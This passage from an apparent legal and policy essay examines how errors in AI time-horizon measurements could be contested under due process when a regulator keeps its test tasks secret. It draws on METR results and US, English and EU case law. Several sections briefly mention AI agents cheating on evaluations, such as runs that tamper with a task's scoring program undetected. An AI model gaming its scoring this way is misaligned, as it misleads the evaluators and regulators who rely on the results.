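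The token budget, which limits how many words and parts of words a model can process, can matter more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. The Decoder reports an even larger effect on time horizon in tests by Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on cybersecurity tasks with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The same proportional increase would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 41 hours.

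Both results come from cybersecurity. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on its broader suite, the horizon barely changed. The right token budget therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. Cost is a weak reason to set a low budget, since AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, although week-long tasks might cost more.

The only complaint a firm near the limit might make about the size of the computation budget is that it was too large, and that no customer would pay for so much. That is a disagreement about what the law is meant to measure, and legislators can settle it by specifying a budget in the statute.

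The regulator can publish the harness code, the settings and the token limit without revealing any tasks. The firm can then run the same harness on its own tasks. It would also need to know how each run in the official test ended, because a run that stopped at the token limit or after a connection failure is different from one where the agent submitted a wrong answer.

The regulator might also test a defective copy of the model. On 11 November 2025 OpenAI told METR which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. The next day METR learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. The firm probably knows more than the regulator about such a defect, and a log of model versions would show which copy the regulator tested.

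### The wrong curve or a mistake in the code

The choice of curve affects the result even when every task and score is correct. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit poorly. The fitting procedure therefore flattens the whole curve, which moves a strong model's 50% point to longer tasks.

METR showed that passing more easy tasks can lower an agent's measured time horizon. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the 40-hour rule, an agent could therefore need a licence because it had failed some easy tasks.

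METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which would reduce a 60-hour result to 39 hours. One alternative, which gives every model the same slope, puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. It predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any of METR's other methods, so a firm would have a respectable argument for using it. The alternatives generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, but that doesn't help a firm if its legal duty depends on the central estimate.

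The firm can't add all these discounts together, because some of them correct the same distortion. For Opus 4.6, METR's adjustment for noisy human times lowers the standard estimate by 36%, but the estimate from the common-slope curve by only 6%. The two adjusted figures are within 15 minutes of each other.

An analyst can also choose a sensible curve and then fit it incorrectly. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not simply look for the values of h and β that made the data most probable. It maximised:

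C × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the data. The second term penalises steep curves, and C sets how much the fit matters compared with the penalty. With C at 10, the penalty flattened the curves enough to distort the results. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A 20% correction would lower an agent's horizon from 48 hours to about 38, so one badly chosen constant could have put a firm under a licensing duty.

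Errors of this kind are the easiest to prove without risking the tasks' secrecy. The firm needs the analysis code and the task-level results, including a coded label for each task's family so that it can reproduce the weights. It can then refit the curve and check the arithmetic itself.

### The least material that would expose each error

The firm can also use task-level results to narrow its other requests. It can recalculate the horizon with each task removed in turn to see which tasks could bring the result below 40 hours. These tasks will usually be among the longest.

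| Error | Usual effect on the horizon | Size in a real case | Least material that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rejects correct work | Too low | Removing seven faulty tasks raised a horizon by 28% | The task itself, with its scoring rule |
| Task accepts incomplete work | Too high | Main fault in 4–9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks | The task itself, with its scoring rule |
| Wrong human time | Either way; probably too high for the best models | One in five single timings off by more than a factor of three | Task-level results with individual timings to raise doubt; the task itself to prove it |
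| Misjudged cheating run | Either way | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts |
| Poor harness or small token budget | Too low | 3.1 hours or 10.5 hours, depending on the budget | Published harness code and settings, with a record of how each run ended |
| Defective model version | Either way | METR had to repeat tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Version records |
| Wrong choice of curve | Usually too high for recent models | Up to 35% | Published code and task-level results |
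| Mistake in the analysis code | Either way | Correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% | Published code and task-level results |

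## What the law requires when the evidence is a secret test

A firm could check much of a 41-hour result using published code and task-level results, but someone has to read a long task to prove that it is faulty or misrated. Whether the firm can insist on that depends on the legal system. The nearest precedents concern an engineer's security clearance, a formula for rating teachers, a dementia drug and a shipment of garlic. They fit the 40-hour rule imperfectly because disclosure in those cases did not threaten to make the evidence useless for the next one.

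### A protected interest

Companies as well as people can claim due process, but only where the government takes away life, liberty or property, so a firm must first show that the result deprives it of one of these. This is easy to show when the firm loses a licence it already holds. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state had to give a driver a hearing before taking away his licence. The same reasoning would cover an AI licence that the regulator withdrew after a new measurement.

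A firm applying for its first licence has a weaker due process claim. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), it needs a legitimate claim of entitlement to the licence, which it lacks if the statute lets officials refuse for any reason they find sufficient. If officials must license anyone who meets listed conditions, several federal appeals courts would recognise an entitlement, although the Supreme Court has never squarely held that applicants have one.

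The dispute over a 41-hour result comes before either of these, because the firm argues that it shouldn't need a licence at all. Below 40 hours, the law leaves it free to sell its agent and gives officials no discretion to stop it, which looks like an entitlement. The regulator could reply that having to apply for a licence takes nothing away until someone refuses the application, but that reply is weak if the firm has to withdraw the agent from sale while it waits. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court said that the assets of a business are property but the activity of doing business is not. The firm would therefore do better to point to signed contracts than to expected profits.

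A firm has a better claim if its agent is already on sale than if it is still in the laboratory. In *Ralls v CFIUS*, Judge Henderson (2014) wrote for a federal appeals court about Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners that had bought four wind farm companies in Oregon. CFIUS, a committee of government officials that reviews foreign acquisitions, found a threat to national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. The court held that Ralls had a protected interest, valued in the record at $6 million. It mattered that Ralls had completed the purchase, whereas JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* points out that most companies notify CFIUS before they close a deal.

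A sensible regulator will want to test agents before release, so most contests would come from firms in the weaker position. The legislature would be wise to remove the doubt by writing a right to contest the measurement into the statute. Otherwise, each case will begin with an argument about property.

### Weighing accuracy against cost

Once a firm has a protected interest, a US court decides how much procedure the government owes it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell told courts to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. George Eldridge had wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a written procedure beforehand and a full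 hearing afterwards were enough.

The private interest in a licensing case is mostly commercial, and a large developer can bear a loss more easily than a disabled worker can. But Powell also gave weight to how long a mistaken decision would last, which in Eldridge's case was more than a year. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a firm that won clearance for its 41-hour agent after a year of litigation might be selling it against rival agents with horizons of about 400 hours.

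On the risk of error, the comparison with Eldridge favours the firm. Powell thought written evidence adequate because disability decisions usually depended on routine medical reports by specialists who had examined the patient. Time horizon measurement is far from routine. METR has had to repair many of its tasks, and the result can depend heavily on how cheating runs are treated. The regulator can reply that Powell judged procedures by how they work in most cases, not in rare exceptions. A 30% error would not move an agent measured at five hours or 400 across the 40-hour line. If most agents are far from that line, the procedure will usually reach the right decision even though the measurements are poor. The firm would want the court to look only at agents near 40 hours, where a modest error changes the outcome.

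The value of extra safeguards depends on what is disclosed and to whom. Releasing the analysis code and the task-level results would let others catch a badly fitted curve, with almost no loss of secrecy. A competent outsider who read the tasks could catch broken scoring rules and doubtful human times that the regulator's staff may have missed. Letting the firm's engineers read them as well would add something, since they know how their model tends to behave, but probably much less, and it would create most of the risk. Powell's test therefore supports access to the tasks by someone outside the regulator more strongly than access by the firm.

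The government's interest is in keeping the suite useful, and the cost of replacing it can be roughly estimated. At an assumed $100 an hour, timing four people on a 160-hour task would cost at least $64,000, so timing a replacement suite with 30 such tasks would cost about $1.9 million. The regulator would also have to write the tasks, pay the people who failed them and wait at least four weeks for the timings. The expense would be serious if every contest used up a suite, but it is small compared with a leading developer's revenue, and a court might ask why the regulator could not charge the firm for replacements.

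Eldridge's case also supports secrecy less than its result suggests. His representative could see everything the agency had relied on, and Powell counted that access among the safeguards that made a hearing unnecessary. A regulator therefore can't cite the decision to justify a short procedure while withholding the evidence it relied on.

### Seeing the government's evidence

The main American authority on seeing the evidence is the Supreme Court's decision in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secret information because of his alleged Communist associations. His employer had to dismiss him, and he went from a salary of $18,000 to about $4,400 as a draftsman. The boards that heard his case relied on confidential reports he never saw and on informants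 the board members had apparently never met.

When government action seriously injures someone and its reasonableness depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. Chief Justice Warren called this principle "relatively immutable". The 40-hour rule depends entirely on one finding of fact, the agent's horizon. Warren added that disclosure matters even more for testimony, because witnesses can be forgetful or biased. Most of a time horizon comes from automatic scoring, but the reviewers who decide which runs count as cheating use judgment, much as witnesses do.

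The decision was narrower than the principle. The U.S. Supreme Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised a procedure without confrontation and cross-examination, and it left open whether they could. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, complained that the majority had discussed a question it claimed not to decide. A regulator enforcing the 40-hour rule under a general power to "evaluate models" may therefore lack authority to withhold its tasks from the firm, so the statute should expressly allow it to keep them secret.

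Later courts have treated Warren's principle as constitutional law. In *Ralls v CFIUS*, Ralls had met officials, given a presentation and answered their questions. The court found this inadequate because the company had not known what it needed to rebut. Due process required notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the judges were unsure that this would have changed the President's mind. The government could keep classified evidence secret. After the case returned to the lower court, the government claimed privilege over parts of only two documents and handed over a large volume of other material, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

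An AI regulator could not rely on the exception for classified evidence. US officials may classify information only if its release could be expected to damage national security. A task that involves breaking into a power company's network might qualify, but a task to speed up a program that tests trading strategies would not, even if the regulator wanted to keep it secret for reuse.

A closer case concerns evidence that is confidential but unclassified. In *Royal Brush v. United States* (2023), customs officials found that an importer had avoided duties on Chinese pencils by sending them through the Philippines. They withheld photographs, information about invoices and parts of their verification reports from the importer. The appeals court called this "a clear violation" of due process, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *Companies May Get Help on Forced Labor Detentions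 from Court Ruling*. Customs had argued that the Trade Secrets Act barred it from sharing such material. According to the firm's *Appeals Court Finds Due Process Violation in Pencils Case*, the court answered that the Act permits any release that due process requires.

The regulator would distinguish the pencils case on the ground that those photographs and invoices concerned one importer's supplier. Customs could investigate the next importer without keeping them secret. But given the court's answer on the Trade Secrets Act, a regulator would still lose if it only labelled its tasks confidential.

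### The federal hearing rules

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, sets stricter rules for formal hearings in Section 556 of Title 5 of the US Code. A party may submit rebuttal evidence and conduct whatever cross-examination is necessary "for a full and true disclosure of the facts". The testimony, exhibits and filings form the exclusive record for the decision, and the agency must make that record available to the parties. The regulator would therefore have to either put its tasks into the record, where the firm could ask to see them, or defend the result without them.

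These rules usually apply only if another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", so the legislature can avoid them by leaving out those words. Section 554, which triggers the hearing rules, also has an exception that seems to fit the 40-hour rule closely. It excludes proceedings "in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The rationale is that a fair test settles some facts better than a trial does, without any need for cross-examination.

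A firm could respond that a time horizon does not rest solely on a test, because staff estimate most of the longer human completion times, choose the harness and decide which runs to reclassify. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, whether the model fell above or below 40 hours depended on how cheating runs were treated, which no test could settle. This is a good argument, but it weakens as the statute fixes more of these choices in advance. Even if a court applied the exception, the firm would keep its constitutional right to see the evidence, because the exception is only statutory.

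### Teachers and a secret formula

The American case most like the 40-hour rule is about schoolteachers. Between 2011 and 2016, the school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers on the basis of these evaluations and, according to Courthouse News, had announced a goal of removing 85% of those it rated ineffective. SAS Institute, a software company, calculated the scores and treated its algorithms as trade secrets. Education Week (2017) reports that neither the district nor the teachers could check the calculations.

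Fifth Circuit law required a school district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Smith (2017) found that the teachers had no meaningful way to show errors in their scores. They couldn't reproduce the scores without the equations, source code and assumptions. Each teacher's score also depended on everyone else's, so an error about one teacher could affect the rest.

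Smith refused to dismiss the claim about unfair procedure but rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The parties settled before trial, so the procedural claim was never finally decided. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of value-added scores to fire Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. Smith's ruling doesn't bind other courts, because it is the decision of a single trial-level judge.

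The ruling is still the best guide to what a US judge might do with a secret score. Smith did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's trade secrets. In his view, if a public body bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. Under the 40-hour rule, that remedy would let the regulator keep its tasks secret but stop it from using the result against the firm. A regulator might find that worse than disclosure, since it can replace a published suite but cannot enforce a licensing rule without a usable test.

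An important difference is that the secret in Houston was the calculation, not the test tasks. METR already publishes its formula, and a regulator could publish its code without helping anyone train on the tasks. The teachers' case therefore gives firms a strong claim to see the code and the task-level results. It bears less directly on the tasks, but the same complaint applies to a scoring rule that nobody outside the regulator can examine.

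### A drug maker and a read-only model

English courts faced a similar problem under the common law duty to consult fairly. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use, had restricted a group of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease. Eisai, which marketed one of the drugs, had received a read-only copy of the economic model NICE used to work out whether they were worth their cost. Eisai could look at the formulas and data but could not change an assumption and run the model again.

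The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai in 2008. Casemine's summary, *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, shows that the main issue was sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. NICE argued that checking the model's quality was its own job, but the judges held that a company couldn't respond intelligently to the central evidence against its drug without being able to test how robust the model was.

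The toy suite of ten 10-hour and ten 160-hour tasks shows what a firm can learn from running a calculation that it couldn't easily learn from reading it. Suppose the agent's horizon is again 40 hours, but its 12 passes in 60 runs on the longer tasks all come from the same two tasks. A firm with the results and the code can remove one of those two tasks and refit the curve. The success rate on long tasks falls to 6 out of 54, or about 11%, and the horizon falls to about 30 hours. The firm now knows that a single task put its agent over the threshold. It would have had trouble learning this from a report that gave only the formula, the average success rates and the final figure.

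NICE also argued that it owed confidentiality to the academic institution that had built the model, and that disclosure would take two or three months and a lot of staff time. According to Casemine, the judges gave the confidentiality argument little weight because public money had paid for the model and NICE had already shared the read-only version under confidentiality undertakings. On the delay, the Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* concludes from the judgment that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh what fairness requires.

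PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that the court ordered NICE to give the working model to every company and organisation in the consultation, with 42 days to examine it and comment. The court did not strike down the guidance in the meantime. The House of Lords refused to hear an appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

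Eisai's victory gives a firm near the 40-hour line a strong claim to a working copy of the horizon calculation, but the ruling doesn't extend easily to the tasks. A cost model works just as well after a drug company has examined it, so disclosure took only time and effort. The order also covered all the companies consulted, and a similar order for the tasks would send them to every developer the regulator might want to test.

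### Experts and garlic in Europe

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the rights of defence against EU bodies, including access to the file, and a right to receive reasons. It applies to the European Commission's evaluations of AI models, and the courts impose similar duties on national authorities applying EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court. Any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, be proportionate and leave their essence intact.

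The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, dealt with technical evidence in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997). A couple had sued a hospital after their daughter died following repeated anaesthetics. A French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed hospital staff and consulted documents without giving the parents a chance to take part. The parents received his report and could criticise it, but the French courts refused to order another.

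The judges in Strasbourg found the procedure unfair. The expert had in effect answered the question before the court, in a field that judges don't know well, so his report was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on the court's view of the facts. The parents needed a chance to comment while he was still gathering evidence, because criticism afterwards came too late. A time horizon measurement would have even more influence under the 40-hour rule, because it would settle the matter by itself. A firm could reasonably argue that it should have a say on the harness, token budget and model version before the regulator runs the test.

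The regulator's best European precedent is *Unitrading Ltd v Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2014. In 2007 a British company imported 86,400 kilograms of garlic into the Netherlands and declared that it came from Pakistan. Dutch customs officers were suspicious and sent samples to a US government laboratory, which measured trace elements and found at least a 98% probability that the garlic was Chinese. The laboratory confirmed the result with a second set of samples. The company received a bill for about €99,000 in extra duty.

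The laboratory disclosed that it had found more than 15 trace elements and had compared them with its data on Pakistan and China. According to a case summary by VATupdate, it would not reveal which regions of the two countries it had used for the comparison, saying that the law restricted access to that information. Dutch customs didn't have the information either, so neither the company nor the Dutch courts could fully check the result.

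The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 47 did not prevent the authorities from relying on the laboratory's result. The company knew the reasons for the decision and had seen every document before the court. The Dutch judges were free to give the result as little weight as they liked, and the company could put forward other evidence about where the garlic came from. But if the company would find it practically impossible or excessively difficult to prove its case without data it couldn't obtain, the national court had to use every procedure available to it, including ordering its own inquiries.

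Under this reasoning, a regulator that submits only its result might appear to be in a stronger position than one that shows the secret tasks to the judge in private. European law normally entitles a party to see whatever its opponent submits to persuade the judge, and Unitrading's complaint failed partly because the laboratory's data had never reached the court. The court's power to order an inquiry prevents regulators from easily avoiding scrutiny by withholding the tasks, provided that judges use it.

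More recently, the same court ruled in a January judgment that customs authorities may value imports by statistical "lowest acceptable prices" only in exceptional circumstances, even where they allege smuggling (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The judgment concerns customs valuation and has little direct bearing on AI tests, but a firm could cite it to show that a convenient statistic doesn't always displace evidence about the actual goods.

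### What made secrecy tolerable

| Case | What was secret | Who held it | Other ways to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Greene* | Informants' statements | Government | His own witnesses | Unlawful without explicit authorisation |
| *Ralls* | Basis of a security finding | Government | None | Right to the unclassified evidence |
| *Royal Brush* | Photographs, invoice details and reports | Government | Few | Violation of due process |
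| *Houston Federation* | Scoring formula and code | Private contractor | None | Claim survived; district settled |
| *Eisai* | Working copy of a cost model | Regulator | Read-only copy | Court ordered release |
| *Mantovanelli* | Interviews and documents behind a report | Court's expert | Criticism afterwards | Unfair hearing |
| *Unitrading* | Laboratory's comparison data | Foreign laboratory | Other evidence of origin | Secrecy allowed, with conditions |

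The factor in the table that best explains the results is whether the challenger had another way to check the evidence. Unitrading could in principle have shown where it bought the garlic or had stored samples tested elsewhere, although the EU court left it to Dutch law whether customs had to help with such a test. The Houston teachers had no comparable check, because a good classroom record would not have shown that the software had miscalculated a score.

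Like the garlic importer, an AI developer can gather its own evidence. It has its own model, knows METR's published method, and can build tasks and measure the horizon itself. But a time horizon changes with the task suite, as GPT-5's did when METR revised its tasks, whereas the garlic's origin is the same whichever laboratory examines it. If the firm measures 30 hours on its own suite and the regulator measures 41 on the secret one, both figures may be correct. When the statute makes the regulator's figure decisive, the firm's evidence doesn't contradict it, so the freedom to bring other evidence is worth very little.

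Who held the secret matters less than one might expect. Dutch customs could not disclose the laboratory's data because it didn't have them, and this seems to have helped its case. The Houston school district didn't have SAS's formula either, but that hurt its case because no public official could check the scores. An AI regulator that writes its own tasks can at least audit them, but it can't claim to be unable to disclose them. If it buys tasks from contractors, it should obtain the right to disclose them. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence*, another challenge to NICE, the institute said it would have liked to release an economic model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of essential data.

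The size of the stakes doesn't reliably predict whether a court will accept secret evidence. Secrecy was acceptable in the garlic case, where only €99,000 was at issue, and unacceptable for teachers who could lose their jobs. But the pencil importer was also disputing customs duties, over a question of origin similar to the one in the garlic case, and it won. The two customs cases seem to have ended differently because they were decided under different legal systems. American courts start from a right to see the evidence, then look for reasons to limit it. In the garlic case, the EU court looked at the proceedings as a whole and was satisfied because independent judges could reject the evidence.

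### The case for each side

The regulator can argue that its evidence is reliable partly because it is secret. A classified report or a trade secret is just as accurate after the other side has read it, but a task that developers have seen may no longer measure anything. The Supreme Court took this kind of harm seriously in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a dispute over an employer's aptitude tests. Disclosure to one firm also harms its rivals and the public, who are not in court. Due process guarantees a party a fair chance to correct mistakes, not access to every document, and the regulator can offer that chance through published code, full results and a second test.

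The firm replies that the regulator writes, runs and marks the test, then decides whether anyone may look for errors. OpenAI and METR are competent organisations and had every reason to be careful, yet both found many errors in tasks they had relied on. They found them because people, often from outside the original team, read the tasks. A firm that has to accept the regulator's assurance is in the same position as the Houston teachers. Its own measurements can't help it, because the law defines the time horizon as whatever the secret suite produces.

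The firm has a stronger argument than the regulator on whether anyone outside the regulator should examine the tasks, but a weaker one on whether its own staff should. Courts in all three systems would probably require the regulator to disclose the code and enough results to rerun the calculation. An American court would probably also refuse to let the regulator rely on tasks that no independent party had been able to check. A European court might accept more secrecy, but only if its judges could disregard the result or order their own inquiry.

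The wording of the 40-hour rule therefore matters, because if a licence depends on the "measured" horizon, a judge who doubts the measurement may have nothing else to decide by. The legislature could instead apply the limit to the agent's horizon on a defined class of work, and treat the secret test as strong but rebuttable evidence of it. A firm could then offer its own measurements as evidence, as Unitrading could have offered proof of where the garlic was grown.

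## Publishing the method and results while withholding the tasks

A regulator can answer many of a firm's questions by publishing the method, the code and the task-level results while withholding the tasks' instructions, files and answers. METR already releases much of its data in this form, and outside analysts have tested how much they can learn from it.

### The disclosure package

For the 40-hour rule, the package would have five parts:

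| Published | Withheld | What a firm could prove |
|---|---|---|
| General scoring rules, including the treatment of cheating runs | Each task's own scoring program and answer | The regulator departed from its own rules |
| Code that fits the curve and calculates the interval | Nothing | The calculation contains a mistake |
| Harness code, settings, token limit and model version | Nothing | The regulator used the wrong settings or tested the wrong model |
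| For each task: a code number, a family code and every human timing, with failures and estimates marked | Names, instructions and files | The result depends on one timing or a guess |
| For each run: pass or fail, how it ended and whether a reviewer changed the score | Transcripts | One task, or a few reviewers' decisions, put the agent over the limit |

A firm could use the package to check that the 41-hour figure follows from the table, but not that the table is right. The table would show the same "pass" for an agent that did the work and one that tampered with the scoring program undetected. Of the errors set out earlier, the firm could therefore prove those in the calculation and settings, but it could only raise doubts about faulty tasks, wrong human times and missed cheating.

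The table should also include other agents' results on the same tasks. A firm that sees only its own results can't tell whether a task it passed is unusually easy. Rivals would object if the regulator released results for products they haven't launched, but it could test older public models on the suite for comparison.

### What outsiders have found in METR's data

METR has released results for individual runs on both versions of its suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 runs on the original version's 170 tasks and 24,008 on the later version's 228. The two releases share 155 tasks, so an analyst can't treat the second as an independent check on the first.

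The most thorough reanalysis appeared in October. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, took the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families. They started from the version of METR's curve that gives every AI model the same slope, then tried two alternatives. One replaces the straight-line effect of log t with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which in this case could never fall as tasks got longer. The other adds item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates candidates' abilities and questions' difficulties together:

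p = σ(a − βθ)

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Here a is the agent's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and f is the spline. The two effects let a family or a single task be harder or easier than expected from its length. If f is a straight line and both effects are zero, this reduces to the common-slope curve.

Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them and scored its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. On average, both alternatives beat the common-slope curve on all 12 scoring measures, and the common-slope curve beat METR's original on 11. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the three curves nearly coincide, so a firm whose model has a horizon near 40 hours would gain little by demanding a spline.

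The exercise still shows why publication is useful. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that some kind of spline would be better, but said it had kept the simpler curve partly to make its methods easy to understand. METR had tried fitting a separate spline for each AI model and had not beaten the common-slope curve, but two outsiders with the results table found a spline that did.

They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite, which stops at about 30 hours. If success rates barely changed with task length near the legal limit, the measured horizon would be very unstable. Suppose an agent passes 55% of its runs on 20-hour tasks and 45% on 80-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of 40 hours. If both rates drop by five percentage points, the horizon halves to 20 hours. If the rates had been 80% and 20%, the same drop would have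 reduced the horizon only to about 34 hours. A firm with task-level results could show a court that its agent's success rate barely changed with task length around the limit, which the final figure alone would not show.

Because the item-response model estimates a difficulty for every task, a firm could also use it to look for long tasks that are unexpectedly easy for agents. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to convert such estimates into hours. The method fits the relationship between difficulty and human completion time on METR's tasks, then predicts times for benchmarks that lack exact ones. A firm could run the same calculation on the secret suite and might find, for example, that a task rated at 160 hours has the pass pattern of a 30-hour task.

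That would justify a closer look, but some work is slow for people and easy for machines, and luck can produce the same pattern. Luck is a more likely explanation when runs on the same task tend to agree, and they do. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Suppose an older agent with a horizon of five hours, on a curve with β = 1, passes a 160-hour task six times out of six. On that curve, its chance of passing each run is 3%. If the runs were independent, the chance of six passes would be less than one in a billion, and the firm would seem to have proved the task faulty. If the runs always agreed, the chance would be 3%, and a suite with thirty 160-hour tasks would contain about one such task by luck.

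### The human times and a missing piece of data

The second reanalysis, which ErnestScribbler posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, examined the human completion times. METR's calculation treats each task's time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons, allowing for tasks with few timings and tasks that nobody completed.

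Errors that differ from task to task widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because they partly cancel out. But if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured 40 hours could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. The analysis estimates the effect of such an error but doesn't show that METR's times contain one.

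The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring about the trend but doesn't help a firm whose agent is near a fixed limit.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data to check. If it had, the hard tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and the doubling time might be wrong. In a licensing case, the opposite pattern would matter more to the firm, because giving the long tasks to slower people would inflate its agent's measured horizon.

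A regulator could prevent this gap by giving each person a code number and listing which tasks each one attempted. An analyst could then compare people who attempted the same tasks, estimate how fast each person was, and adjust the times. The list would reveal nothing about the tasks, although the regulator would have to make sure nobody could identify the workers.

### What the results can give away

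A table of failures shows a developer where its agent is weak, and descriptive row labels would also show which skills to train. Using only public task descriptions, *How to game the METR plot* recommended cybersecurity contests. A row-by-row record of failures would make such advice more precise, so the regulator should identify tasks and families by code number.

A firm might be able to break the code because its own servers handled the test. Even if it stored none of the text, it may have kept the time and length of each request. If the regulator's table gives start times or exact token counts, the firm can match each row to an exchange on its servers. The regulator can avoid this by leaving out those columns and recording only whether a run reached its limit.

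Even if every release gave the tasks new code numbers, a firm could match them from one table to the next, because each task's row shows which comparison models passed and failed it. The firm could then see which tasks its new model passed that its old one had failed, and infer whether a round of training had worked. It would learn more if it could submit many slightly different models and receive a table for each, so the regulator should release results only for the version it formally measures.

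Rounding the human times would be a poor safeguard. If the regulator rounded each to the nearest power of two, a published time could differ from the real one by up to 41%, which is too imprecise for a firm that needs to show its 41-hour result is 3% too high. Publishing the exact times without task descriptions would give a developer almost nothing to train on.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

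American banks have contested a similar arrangement for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began testing whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Each year it creates a hypothetical recession scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%. The Fed's models use the scenario and data on each bank's assets to project the bank's losses. Since 2020 the results have directly set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra loss-absorbing capital that the bank must hold. The Fed disclosed a good deal about the models but never the full details.

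In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the tests, and the banks' trade associations sued it the same month. The Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that models with such direct legal effects were rules, so the Fed had to publish them and invite comments before using them. It also called the models "secret law" that violated due process, because banks could not know what the law required of them. The motion asked the court to stop the Fed from enforcing the buffers after October 2026 unless the Fed first put the models and scenarios out for comment.

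An AI firm could use both arguments. The motion cites a federal appeals court decision, *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), which treated an environmental agency's model as a rule even though the model itself imposed no obligations. The formula for a time horizon determines which firms need a licence, so it looks even more like a rule.

The Fed defended its secrecy in court by arguing that a bank that knew every detail could rearrange its business to improve its result without becoming much safer. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own, and all miss the same risks.

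On 24 October 2025, a week before the date by which the banks had asked for a ruling, the Fed changed course and proposed to publish the models. Under the proposal (Federal Reserve, 2025), it would disclose the model documentation and scenarios every year, and take comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models before using them. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the step would promote due process and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit.

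Governor Michael Barr, her predecessor in that role, voted against the proposal. According to Hintze (2026), in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*, Barr expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. He also thought yearly comment rounds would slow changes to the models. In an earlier speech he had compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Randal Quarles, a previous vice chair, had conceded in 2018 that banks might game a more open test, but thought examiners could catch them by watching their portfolios for changes.

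In an April 2026 letter to Bowman, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, senators who opposed disclosure cited the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator had to disclose its stress-test models and scenarios in full, the companies passed, and in 2008 the government had to rescue them at a cost of $187.5 billion. The letter also says that those tests relied on stale assumptions, which weakens the example, because such assumptions could have caused the same failure even if the tests had been secret.

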